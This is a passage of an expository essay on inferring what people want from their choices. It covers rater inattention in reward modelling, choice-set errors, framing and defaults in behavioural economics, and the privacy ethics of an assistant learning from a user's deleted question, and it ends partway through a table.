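The default covers habits such as favouring the longer reply. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the log odds are 1, which has several possible explanations. With no default, A may be better by 1 and raters may be paying full attention, or A may be better by 4 and raters may notice only a quarter of the difference. With a default of 1 in favour of A, the two replies may be equally good. With a default of 3 in favour of A and full attention, B may be better by 2. Xing proves that no number of picks can separate these cases without other evidence. An even split may therefore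 mean that two replies are equally good, or that one contains a serious error few raters notice.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they pick B over C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model that weights the three pairs equally ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

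Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores can reproduce it, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess may not come from attention because, as Xing points out, the votes pool many people and many kinds of prompt, which can also produce cycles. In a separate case study on a perceptual task, Xing illustrates how response times and gaze can add information that the picks leave out. The theorem covers picks alone, and by-products such as these may help with the problem it describes.

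### Assumptions, known cases and asking

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree about who wants what and who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, not that inferring preferences is hopeless. These assumptions are beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An engineer can build in some of them. The formula with β is one such assumption, because under it people are more likely to do what serves them better.

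However, Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that when a reward function is inferred from behaviour, very mild errors in the model of that behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. The β formula can account for someone who slips now and then, but it works much less well for someone who puts off a dreaded conversation nine times out of ten, because it would imply that they don't want to have it.

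Common methods of reward learning can misread even a perfectly rational person by mistaking a means for something the person wants for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two cars partly by how well each will age. Similarly, a system that watched someone rewrite a CV every evening might conclude that they enjoy the task, when they are doing it to get a job.

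Language models may provide better assumptions. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that we assume a student chose Brown University over Penn State for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats both as possible reasons, but language models asked to explain a choice in words reliably give sensible reasons. However, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models infer preferences wrongly from behaviour, and copy what people do even when it isn't a sign of what they prefer. It suggests that published studies of human biases may strengthen those biases in the models, even though the studies describe the behaviour as biased. An assistant with this fault might well treat a common mistake as something people want.

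Another approach is to learn from behaviour whose true reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on such examples, so that it learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without a theory of why people act as they do. The model came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour, and did well on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were poor. But the behaviour it is used on must come from the same distribution as the behaviour it was trained on. For deleted drafts, an engineer would need many people who had deleted something and then explained why, and people willing to explain may have been less ashamed than those who weren't.

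People also change as they learn to use a system. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They prove that some methods can recover the person's preferences under certain conditions, and that no method can guarantee this in other cases.

The simplest approach is to ask people. Wojtowicz and colleagues had about 450 people choose between actions in moral dilemmas and another 449 choose between films. After each choice, the software displayed an inference, such as that the person loves emotionally rich films, which the person could remove or change. Adding these edits to the record of choices improved predictions of later choices, and people preferred the resulting profiles of themselves. This is good evidence for asking people about their film choices. Asking about a deleted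 question is more awkward, because asking whether the user deleted it out of embarrassment reveals that the assistant saw it.

Answers can also mislead. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people may not report their preferences honestly and that a question's wording can sway them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an answer is also behaviour, and taking it as true means making a normative assumption. That assumption is usually better than any an engineer could make about deletions, because the person at least knows what they are being asked.

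### Which options did the person think they had?

The formula with β also depends on the list of options, which the engineer usually has to guess. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

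Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulation. A simulated person showed a robot the best path across a grid with lava, choosing from a limited set of paths. The robot then inferred what the person wanted while assuming a different set. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by acting on this inference instead of one based on the true set. The mistake typically made no difference, and median regret was zero for every type of error. But average regret was 2.06 when the robot assumed the person could take a path better than any actually available and also didn't know about some of the person's paths. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's paths plus better ones.

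A few very bad cases account for much of that average. In one, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. This path was the longest and had the most lava of those the robot imagined, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long path with a lot of lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that engineers err on the side of assuming too many options. The evidence for this is fairly weak. When the best path was open to both, assuming too many options reduced regret by only 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49, over 24 simulated cases. The example of the shopper with the peanuts also involves assuming too many options.

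Engineers can easily make the same mistake with chat assistants. A user who has never noticed the thumbs-down button stays silent whether the reply is good or bad, so the silence is not evidence. An engineer who assumes they saw the button will count the silence as mild approval. Or suppose the assistant has a private mode that keeps no record, and the person who deleted the question about quitting didn't know about it. They thought their only options were to ask on the record or not ask. An engineer who assumes they knew about private mode will wrongly conclude that they didn't want even a private answer.

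Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could check its list of options with the person. An assistant could do this with a private-mode button next to the text box. A user who presses it has expressed a preference, and the engineer no longer has to interpret the deletion.

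## The view that only choices made under good conditions should count

The person who deleted the question about quitting didn't know the assistant had a private mode, so they chose from fewer options than they really had. Researchers who treat all behaviour as evidence would try to work out which options the person thought they had. Some behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from standard theory, would disregard the deletion. They agree that choices are the main evidence of what people want, but they count only those made under good conditions.

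Their reason is that frames can change what people choose. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, studied records from a large American firm that changed the default for its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. When the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% stayed in. The employer's contributions were the same either way, so the default seems to have determined enrollment for more than a third of employees. Their choice under either default is not good evidence of whether they wanted a pension.

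The same thing happens with prices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. The median value was $7.12 among students who had just received a mug and were asked whether they would sell it, and $3.12 among students who were choosing between a mug and money. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the cash, so it is hard to find a good reason for the difference. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

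### Rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying on the parts of a person's behaviour that stay the same whatever the frame. They treat a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame, such as the default or the time of day. With C(X, d) for what the person would choose there, they rank x above y, written x P* y, when

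y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

Someone unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. Suppose an assistant offers a user short, detailed and funny CV summaries in varying order. If the user never chooses the funny one when the short one is available, the short one ranks higher. If they choose whichever of the short and detailed ones comes first, neither of those two ranks above the other.

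An incomplete ranking can still be useful. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. We can conclude that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them, without choosing an exact value.

This ranking never forms a cycle, however inconsistent the choices. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, someone offered all three could choose none of them, because each would rank below another available option. Bernheim and Rangel give an example with the same pattern as the choices of the hotel guest described earlier. Their criterion ranks hotel A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked, because the guest chooses C from that pair and A from all three. This result depends on knowing what the guest chooses when offered all three. Data for reward models usually consist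 of pairs, and the pairs alone would rank the hotels in a cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion ranks more pairs of options than any other that never counts another option on a menu as an improvement on the one someone picked.

This caution means that the criterion often gives no answer where one would be most useful. Suppose the person with the CV decides at breakfast that they would rather spend the evening finishing it than watching videos, but when evening comes they pick the videos. They have now chosen each option over the other, so the criterion ranks neither higher and can't help an assistant decide whether to offer a video or open the CV.

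Gul and Pesendorfer's test for compulsive consumption would favour the breakfast choice, because it goes by what the person would have committed to in advance. Bernheim and Rangel don't think choices can justify favouring it. Some people trust the earlier choice because the temptation was still far off. Others trust the later one because we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us. Asking the person which of their two choices should prevail doesn't help. They would have to answer before the evening, at the same distance from the temptation as at breakfast, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made at that distance. A further choice about whether to trust that answer would raise the same problem.

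### Disqualifying a choice

Sometimes there is evidence that one of two conflicting choices was made badly. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or that the person is blind, we would go by the choice of x. They would also discount the American visitor's step into a London road without looking right, and go by what the visitor does after noticing the traffic. For addiction, they cite neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when drug-related cues are present, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide. Evidence like this could justify following a breakfast choice over one that conflicts with it.

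However, the evidence can only be used to exclude choices. Bernheim and Rangel say they don't propose using other information as a substitute for choices. A choice counts as a mistake only if the person misunderstood their options and chooses differently when they understand them, so a choice isn't excluded merely because it looks unwise to an observer.

This suggests a use for pauses and gaze that neither of the earlier views offers, which is to judge the quality of a choice rather than to infer what the person wanted. Suppose a rater compares two replies of 600 words each and picks the left-hand one after two seconds. The rater can't have read both, so an engineer could drop the pick, but the short time isn't evidence that the right-hand reply was better. On Bernheim and Rangel's view, the mouse and gaze data that Chang and colleagues collected would only help to decide which of the workers'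 stated preferences to keep.

Dropping labels made under poor conditions is a modest use of the data, but it is probably safer than reversing them. A wrongly dropped label loses one comparison, while a wrongly reversed one trains the model in the wrong direction. Dropping labels can still skew the model, though. If busy people rate quickly and also like short replies, a reward model trained without their choices will suit people with time to read.

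Someone also has to decide which conditions are good. A developer could dismiss any inconvenient choice as hasty. Bernheim and Rangel ask for evidence that the person failed to process information, and suggest checking, when in doubt, whether restoring the suspect choice changes the conclusions. An engineer could do this by training the reward model with and without the hurried choices.

The deleted question shows how narrow the test is. The deletion counts as a choice not to send if the person understood their situation and deleted the question because their employer pays for the account. If they deleted it because they didn't know about private mode, they misunderstood their options, and the deletion is excluded. The engineer can't use the typing instead, because the person typed under the same misunderstanding. That leaves no record of whether they wanted a private answer. In principle,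 the engineer could reinterpret the choice as one made from the options the person thought they had, which Freedman and colleagues' work on robots encourages. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that this is usually beyond what economics, neuroscience and psychology can do.

Economists can sometimes correct for poor attention without observing it. They must assume something about how attention works, because if people may consider just one option at a time, their choices fit any ranking. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, assume that removing an option never makes someone less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. Suppose a user picks the short summary 50% of the time from the short, detailed and funny ones, but only 40% of the time once the funny one is removed. Under this assumption, the drop can't come from times when the user ignored the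 funny one, so it must come from times when they considered both and chose the short one. They therefore prefer the short summary to the funny one. This method needs many choices by the same person, or by people who share a ranking, and most pairs will not show such a pattern.

### Estimating what people want when the default matters

Another approach is to assume that people have preferences that stay the same across frames, and to model how a frame distorts them. Salant and Rubinstein took this approach in a 2008 paper on choice with frames. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the paper represents a decision as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. The frame triggers a rule of thumb, and that rule and the underlying preference together determine the choice. Suppose people keep the default unless another option is better by at least some fixed amount. Someone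 who leaves the default then clearly prefers the alternative, while someone who keeps it may be close to indifferent or may like the default very much.

If the model is right, an observer can infer preferences from choices. But Goldin and Reck point out that the answer often depends on which of several models the observer picks, and the data may not distinguish them. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion avoids this problem, but it usually requires observing the same person in several frames, and most datasets contain one choice per person. Goldin and Reck therefore estimate preferences for groups, using weaker assumptions.

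Suppose 80% of employees enrol in a pension plan when enrolment is the default, and 30% enrol when they have to sign up. The 30% who sign up are choosing against the default, so they would presumably also have stayed enrolled if enrolment had been automatic. The 20% who opt out of automatic enrolment would presumably not have signed up. If employees were assigned a default at random, both figures apply to the whole workforce.

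| Group | When enrolment is the default | When they have to sign up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want it regardless | Enrolled | Enrolled | 30% |
| Reject it regardless | Not enrolled | Not enrolled | 20% |
| Follow the default | Enrolled | Not enrolled | 50% |

Half of the employees choose consistently, and 60% of them favour enrolment (30 divided by 30 + 20). In general, if a share Y₁ choose an option when it is the default and Y₀ choose it when it is not, the share of consistent choosers who favour it is

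Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

The calculation assumes that nobody chooses against the default in both cases, signing up when they aren't enrolled and opting out when they are. Such people would be counted in both the 30% and the 20%, even though their choices are inconsistent. It also assumes that the default doesn't change what people want, and that consistent choosers pick what they prefer. This last assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults. Someone too impatient to save might refuse the pension either way, even though they would be better off with it.

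The preferences of the 50% who follow the default are unknown, because their choices would look the same whether all of them wanted the pension or none did. The share of all employees who want it could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Up to 20% of employees could be contrarians, which would leave only 10% who enrol regardless and widen the range to between 10% and 100%.

In the real pension data, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those favoured enrolment. Goldin and Reck estimated what the others wanted in several ways. If employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have similar preferences whether or not they follow the default, about 71% of those who followed it wanted the pension. A model in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them gave 56%. Both methods put the figure for the whole workforce at roughly 70–75%, which is fairly reassuring.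 But the gap between 56% and 71% comes entirely from assumptions about people whose choices don't reveal their preferences.

Better evidence comes from a change, such as more time or a simpler form, that makes people less likely to follow the frame but doesn't affect what they want. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for a company that wants to use its customers' data. At first, 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. So 75% choose the same way under both defaults, and 53% of those favour sharing. After the company simplifies its privacy settings, the figures become 45% and 50%, so 95% choose consistently. The additional 20% is made up of 5% who want to share their data and 15% who do not, so three-quarters of the people who stopped following the default would rather keep their data private. If real figures looked like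 this, permission obtained through a confusing default would be poor evidence that people had agreed.

The method also applies to the order of replies, which directly affects reward models. Suppose 80% of raters pick reply A when it is on the left and 30% pick it when it is on the right. A developer who shuffles the order will record A as the winner 55% of the time, while 60% of the consistent raters favour it. In a Bradley-Terry model, 55% corresponds to a difference in scores of about 0.2, and 60% to about 0.4. Shuffling keeps the left-hand position from systematically helping one system's replies, but here it halves the measured difference in scores. Goldin and Reck note that a referendum result also moves towards an even split when the organisers randomise between two wordings of the question.

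Other frames, such as a "bestseller" badge, make an option look better. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) models this by adding a bonus to the value of whatever carries the badge, and examines which sales figures could result. In one example, 70% of customers buy product A when nothing has a badge, 45% when only B or only C has one, and 10% when both do. No group of customers who fit the model could produce these figures. A badge on B draws away 25% of customers, and so does a badge on C. Anyone who leaves A when both have badges is leaving for one of them, and would have left for that one alone. So at most 50% should leave, and at least 20% should still buy A. Figures like these can show that a model of the frame is wrong even when nobody knows what any single customer wants.

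### When an impulsive self makes some of the choices

A default affects a single decision, but people make hundreds of small decisions on a video feed or a social network. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without thinking. The host assumes the guest loves crisps and so refills the bowl, but the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

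In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a user's behaviour. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, knowing what the impulsive self is likely to do there. The model has four parameters:

- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
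- Span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- Value, v, is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- The outside option, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time. So for a user who visits, the average results are

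items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Span q | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 6 |

An engineer who measures only engagement, here the number of items consumed, can't tell the second row from the last. Engagement has risen from 5 to 6 in both, but in one the user is worse off and in the other better off. As the engineer makes the content more moreish, engagement rises until users suddenly quit. If only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves users with no net benefit. But if more moreish content is also more valuable to the reflective self, the net benefit can rise for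 a while before it falls.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, there are only two reasons. It may be more moreish than the best content, or it may have a longer span but a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have done. For example, if content has no moreishness, a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.3, users consume 10 items and gain 3, compared with 5 items and a gain of 5 in the first row of the table. Similarly, a chat assistant that needs ten exchanges to fix a CV instead of five could look more engaging. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

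Engineers can find out which kind of content they have by surveying users after a visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. Engineers can also look at how many people choose to visit, because in this model the reflective self makes that decision. Opening the app is therefore a choice made under better conditions than watching the next video, and it deserves more weight.

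The platform in the model tries only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from selling advertisements. The model's main weakness is that Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's preferences to be the person's real ones. This is plausible in the crisps example but less obvious for someone who enjoys an evening of videos and feels guilty the next morning. Bernheim and Rangel declined to take a side in cases like that.

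### Is there a true preference underneath?

Infante and colleagues criticize the idea that people have consistent preferences hidden by their mistakes. They call the attempt to recover such preferences "preference purification", and argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that contains all the known biases. They object that nobody explains how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

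They ask us to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. It is hard to see why SuperReasoner's choice would be unaffected by where the cake is. Intelligence and memory help with working out the consequences of eating cake, but they don't determine how appealing cake should be, and seeing it up close may make it more appealing to anyone. If so, Joe's preference about cake would still depend on where it is placed, even after his errors of reasoning were removed.

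An experiment with snacks raises the same difficulty. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar. They knew what the snacks were and that hunger comes and goes. Hunger seems to have changed how vividly they imagined eating, and it isn't clear that either the hungry or the full workers were making a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when a household pays more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. But tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and there is no similar way to rank an apple and a Mars bar.

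Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Bernheim finds this convincing, and quotes Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who described it as one of the main themes of three decades of research on decisions. Someone may be worried about money, pleased with their work and irritated by a mosquito bite all at once, without any overall sense of how well things are going. They weigh these up only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights can depend on what the situation brings to mind.

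Bernheim therefore concedes much of the objection. In this 2016 paper, he treats "true preferences" as a fiction that may be useful in models but shouldn't be taken literally. The ranking based on unambiguous choice survives because it doesn't require a consistent preference to exist. If someone weighs things differently in different frames, some comparisons have no answer, and the ranking leaves them open.

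Bernheim can still disqualify some choices, because he distinguishes what people care about for its own sake from the means they use to get it. Someone who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears picks a yellow box over a red one because they think it contains bananas. The yellow box actually contains pears, and the red one contains apples. The choice of box is a mistake, as we can tell from the person's own choices among fruit they can see. We have no such grounds for calling their taste in fruit a mistake. By this test, the hurried rater's pick is still suspect because the rater didn't know what was in the replies, but the hungry worker's choice of a Mars bar is not.

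If people construct their preferences, why should their choices count for more than their ratings or reports of happiness, which they also construct? Bernheim answers that someone who chooses is trying to pick what is best for them overall, which is also what a policy-maker acting for them wants to know. Someone who answers a question may have a narrower aim. A guest at a party might say that wine would make them happier but choose a soft drink because they have to drive home. The thumbs-up button raises the same concern, because users may press it when a reply is correct, polite or pleasant to read, and the button doesn't specify which of these to rate.

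Others defend purification without assuming an inner agent who already has the purified preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* treats rationality as structural, meaning roughly that it concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, not how the person reasons. A purified preference is then one that meets this standard. However, preferences that don't fit together can usually be repaired in more than one way. For example, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each option, so the standard theory of choice under risk requires matching answers. Changing either answer would satisfy the theory, which gives no reason to change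 one rather than the other.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman relies less on hidden preferences. As Infante and colleagues explain, he thinks people's preferences are only evidence of what makes their lives go well, and inattention or addiction can make them poor evidence. An engineer could therefore discount a distorted choice without knowing what the person would have chosen without the distortion. In a reply, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

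The objection is strongest against methods that infer missing preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective self has stable preferences, and Goldin and Reck's estimates for employees who follow the default assume that those employees prefer one option or the other. Goldin and Reck suggest that readers who doubt their assumption use only the result for consistent choosers.

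Constructed preferences also limit what an engineer can learn from the deleted question. The draft shows what the person really wants only if they had already made up their mind about quitting. They may have typed the question to see how it looked written down, and been undecided both before and after deleting it.

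## The view that a decision to withhold should be respected

The economists and machine-learning researchers discussed so far disagree about what the deleted question reveals. Some privacy theorists think an assistant should not use it, even if it reveals exactly what the person wants, because the person had the right to decide whether to send it.

In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote that each person ordinarily has a right to determine "to what extent his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions shall be communicated to others" (quoted by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). To explain why people should have this right, Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, adopt the philosopher Andrei Marmor's account, on which privacy protects our interest in having reasonable control over how we present ourselves, including showing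 different sides of ourselves to different people. Someone may complain about their job to a sister and sound cheerful about it to a colleague. The person with the CV chose to appear to the assistant as someone who wanted help with a CV, and an assistant that also responds to the deleted question overrides that choice.

Marmor says "reasonable" control because nobody can fully control how others see them, and nobody should have too much control over it. A job applicant who turns up late can't insist that the interviewer ignore it. So the view doesn't let people veto everything others conclude about them, and its defenders have to explain why unsent words deserve protection. The best explanation is probably that the send button exists to let people decide which words the other party gets, and a system that reads the words anyway makes the button partly a sham. The case for protecting pauses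 is weaker because they have no such button.

Courts also ignore some informative evidence. An American criminal court will usually exclude drugs that the police found in an illegal search, although the drugs are real and the defendant may well be guilty. Courts usually refuse to make lawyers reveal what clients told them in confidence, because clients who feared exposure would tell them less. The second rule is closer to the case of the deleted draft, since it protects communication that people might otherwise avoid. The comparison is imperfect because courts exclude evidence mainly to protect people from an opponent, whereas the assistant is supposed to be helping the person it learns from. The rule about lawyers also has exceptions, for example when a client wants help with a crime.

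### Typing, waiving and inferring

A company might reply that the person gave up their privacy by typing the question into its text box. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people can give up a right to privacy without meaning to, for instance by leaving a picture where others would have to go to some trouble not to see it. Rumbold and Wilson disagree because they think people can only waive a right on purpose. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in their car hasn't given the car away. By the same reasoning, a person doesn't waive their right to privacy by typing into a box that secretly records keystrokes.

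Rumbold and Wilson extend this to inferences. In their example, an actress posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep private. A researcher infers the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. They think the researcher violates her right to privacy, because she meant to publish the DNA but not the diagnosis.

The strongest opposition comes from Mainz (2022). *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* argues that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's example, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his new pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of this type of truck usually vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones would rather Tim didn't know, but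 he chose to talk about the truck and the other data were public, so Mainz can't see where Tim did anything wrong.

If Tim did wrong Jones, odd duties seem to follow. Had Tim already known about the correlation and known he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have had some obligation to look away when Jones drove home, or to put his fingers in his ears when Jones started talking about the truck. Rumbold and Wilson accept a similar consequence. They think that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and knew she was hiding something, he would infringe her right merely by trying to deduce her disorder from her stories. Mainz reasonably finds this hard to believe.

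Mainz's argument is more convincing for people than for software. People often can't help noticing things, but an assistant uses a deleted draft only because engineers built it to record drafts and learn from them. Mainz would say this makes no difference, since Tim's model was software too, but his principle covers only information that was legitimately obtained. He also suggests that someone who gets information by deception, knowing it reveals more than the other person realises, may not have obtained it legitimately. A company that records what users delete, while letting them believe it receives only what they send, seems to do this. Mainz's principle therefore supports drawing any inference from the CV request, but leaves open whether the company may draw any from the deleted question.

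Even people who deny that there is a right to privacy could object to using the draft. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* argues that acquiring information is a change in someone's internal state, not an action, so nobody can have a right that others not acquire it. But people can still have rights against particular ways of getting information, such as recording keystrokes, and against particular uses of it, such as slipping career advice into a reply about a CV.

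### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum starts from social settings rather than from what individuals agreed to. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. A patient who describes a symptom to a doctor loses no privacy, because doctors are supposed to know about symptoms, but does lose privacy if the doctor tells an advertiser.

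Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features, and judging privacy requires considering all five.

| Feature | Patient and doctor | The deleted question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom it is about) | The patient | The person with the CV |
| Sender | The patient | The software behind the text box |
| Recipient | The doctor | The company that runs the assistant |
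| Type of information | A symptom | Thoughts of leaving a job |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it flows) | In confidence | None agreed, since the person chose not to send it |

Changing one feature can make an acceptable flow of information wrong. Ten strangers who each glance into your shopping trolley on ten different days learn very little, while a data broker who records all ten trips learns a lot. Defending the broker because the trolley was in plain view ignores the change of recipient. With the deleted question, the sender and the terms look wrong.

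An information flow that breaks an established norm can still be justified, because some new practices are improvements. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the old norm, then compares it with the new practice on three grounds: the interests of those affected, wider values such as freedom of thought, and the purposes of the setting. The third ground is the most distinctive. For example, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and sometimes other people's. The same ground can also support disclosure, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

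There is some evidence that people hold back when they think someone is watching. In June 2013 newspapers revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was monitoring. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics then fell, and Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events may explain part of the change, and people may fear a government more than the company behind a chat assistant. But looking up an article is a fairly mild act, and someone who would avoid even that might well stop drafting awkward questions in a box they knew was recording them. The company would then no longer get the signal, and the user would have lost a place to think.

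The theory is hard to apply to chat assistants because the norms are unsettled. People use the same assistant as a search engine, a secretary and a confidant, and we expect different things of each. Nissenbaum acknowledges that many new practices have no obvious predecessor, and suggests mapping the five features and considering interests, values and purposes directly. That seems sensible, but people are often left with a list of considerations and must still argue about the answer. She also concedes critical theorists' objection that norms may have become established because they suit the powerful.

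Permission to hold data doesn't settle what a company may infer from it. Nissenbaum's example is the American retailer Target, which worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. Customers accepted that the shop knew what they had bought, but were shocked that it knew about the pregnancy. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold shopping records, they may also hold whatever they infer from them. Nissenbaum thinks it is at least as plausible that the stricter norms about pregnancy should restrict what shops do with records of toiletries and vitamins. Regulators already treat some physical ingredients more strictly because of what can be made from them. After several bombings, for example, the US government proposed requiring buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which had been freely available, to register.

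She admits that the theory struggles with what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, motion-sensor readings and reaction times. We have norms about who may know that someone is ill or looking for work, but none about who may know how long they took to press a key. One manufacturer of smart lighting told her that privacy was irrelevant to its product because the sensors recorded only light, temperature and movement, but these readings can reveal where people are in a building. Researchers have also tried to predict impulsivity from phone data that include how fast people respond to messages. By the time anyone knows what a pause reveals, a company may have been recording pauses for years. Contextual integrity therefore gives much clearer guidance about the deleted question, which is in plain English, than about the pause before it.

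### What users objected to when they saw the inferences

Whether ordinary users share these objections is partly an empirical question. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, had 18 regular ChatGPT users examine inferences that a language model drew from their chat histories. The software extracted facts from each person's messages, then guessed at things the person hadn't stated. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that someone feels pressure to work while ill. Each guess linked to the messages it was based on.

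The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the software added the one it scored as most sensitive from the rest. That made twelve per person and 215 in total, as one was missing. Participants rated each inference on five-point scales and then discussed their views in interviews.

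Most participants reacted with curiosity. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated themselves more interested (4.3) than upset (1.7). One compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One participant read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows". She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to draw it from her chats.

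Misrepresentation also made participants uncomfortable. They rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job advert as a fact about the person who had pasted it in. Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. Participants also rated 23 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know. Many objected when the software turned material from a task into a claim about them, such as when it inferred an interest in acting from brainstorming for a course on acting in business.

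Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Who would use the inference, and for what | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
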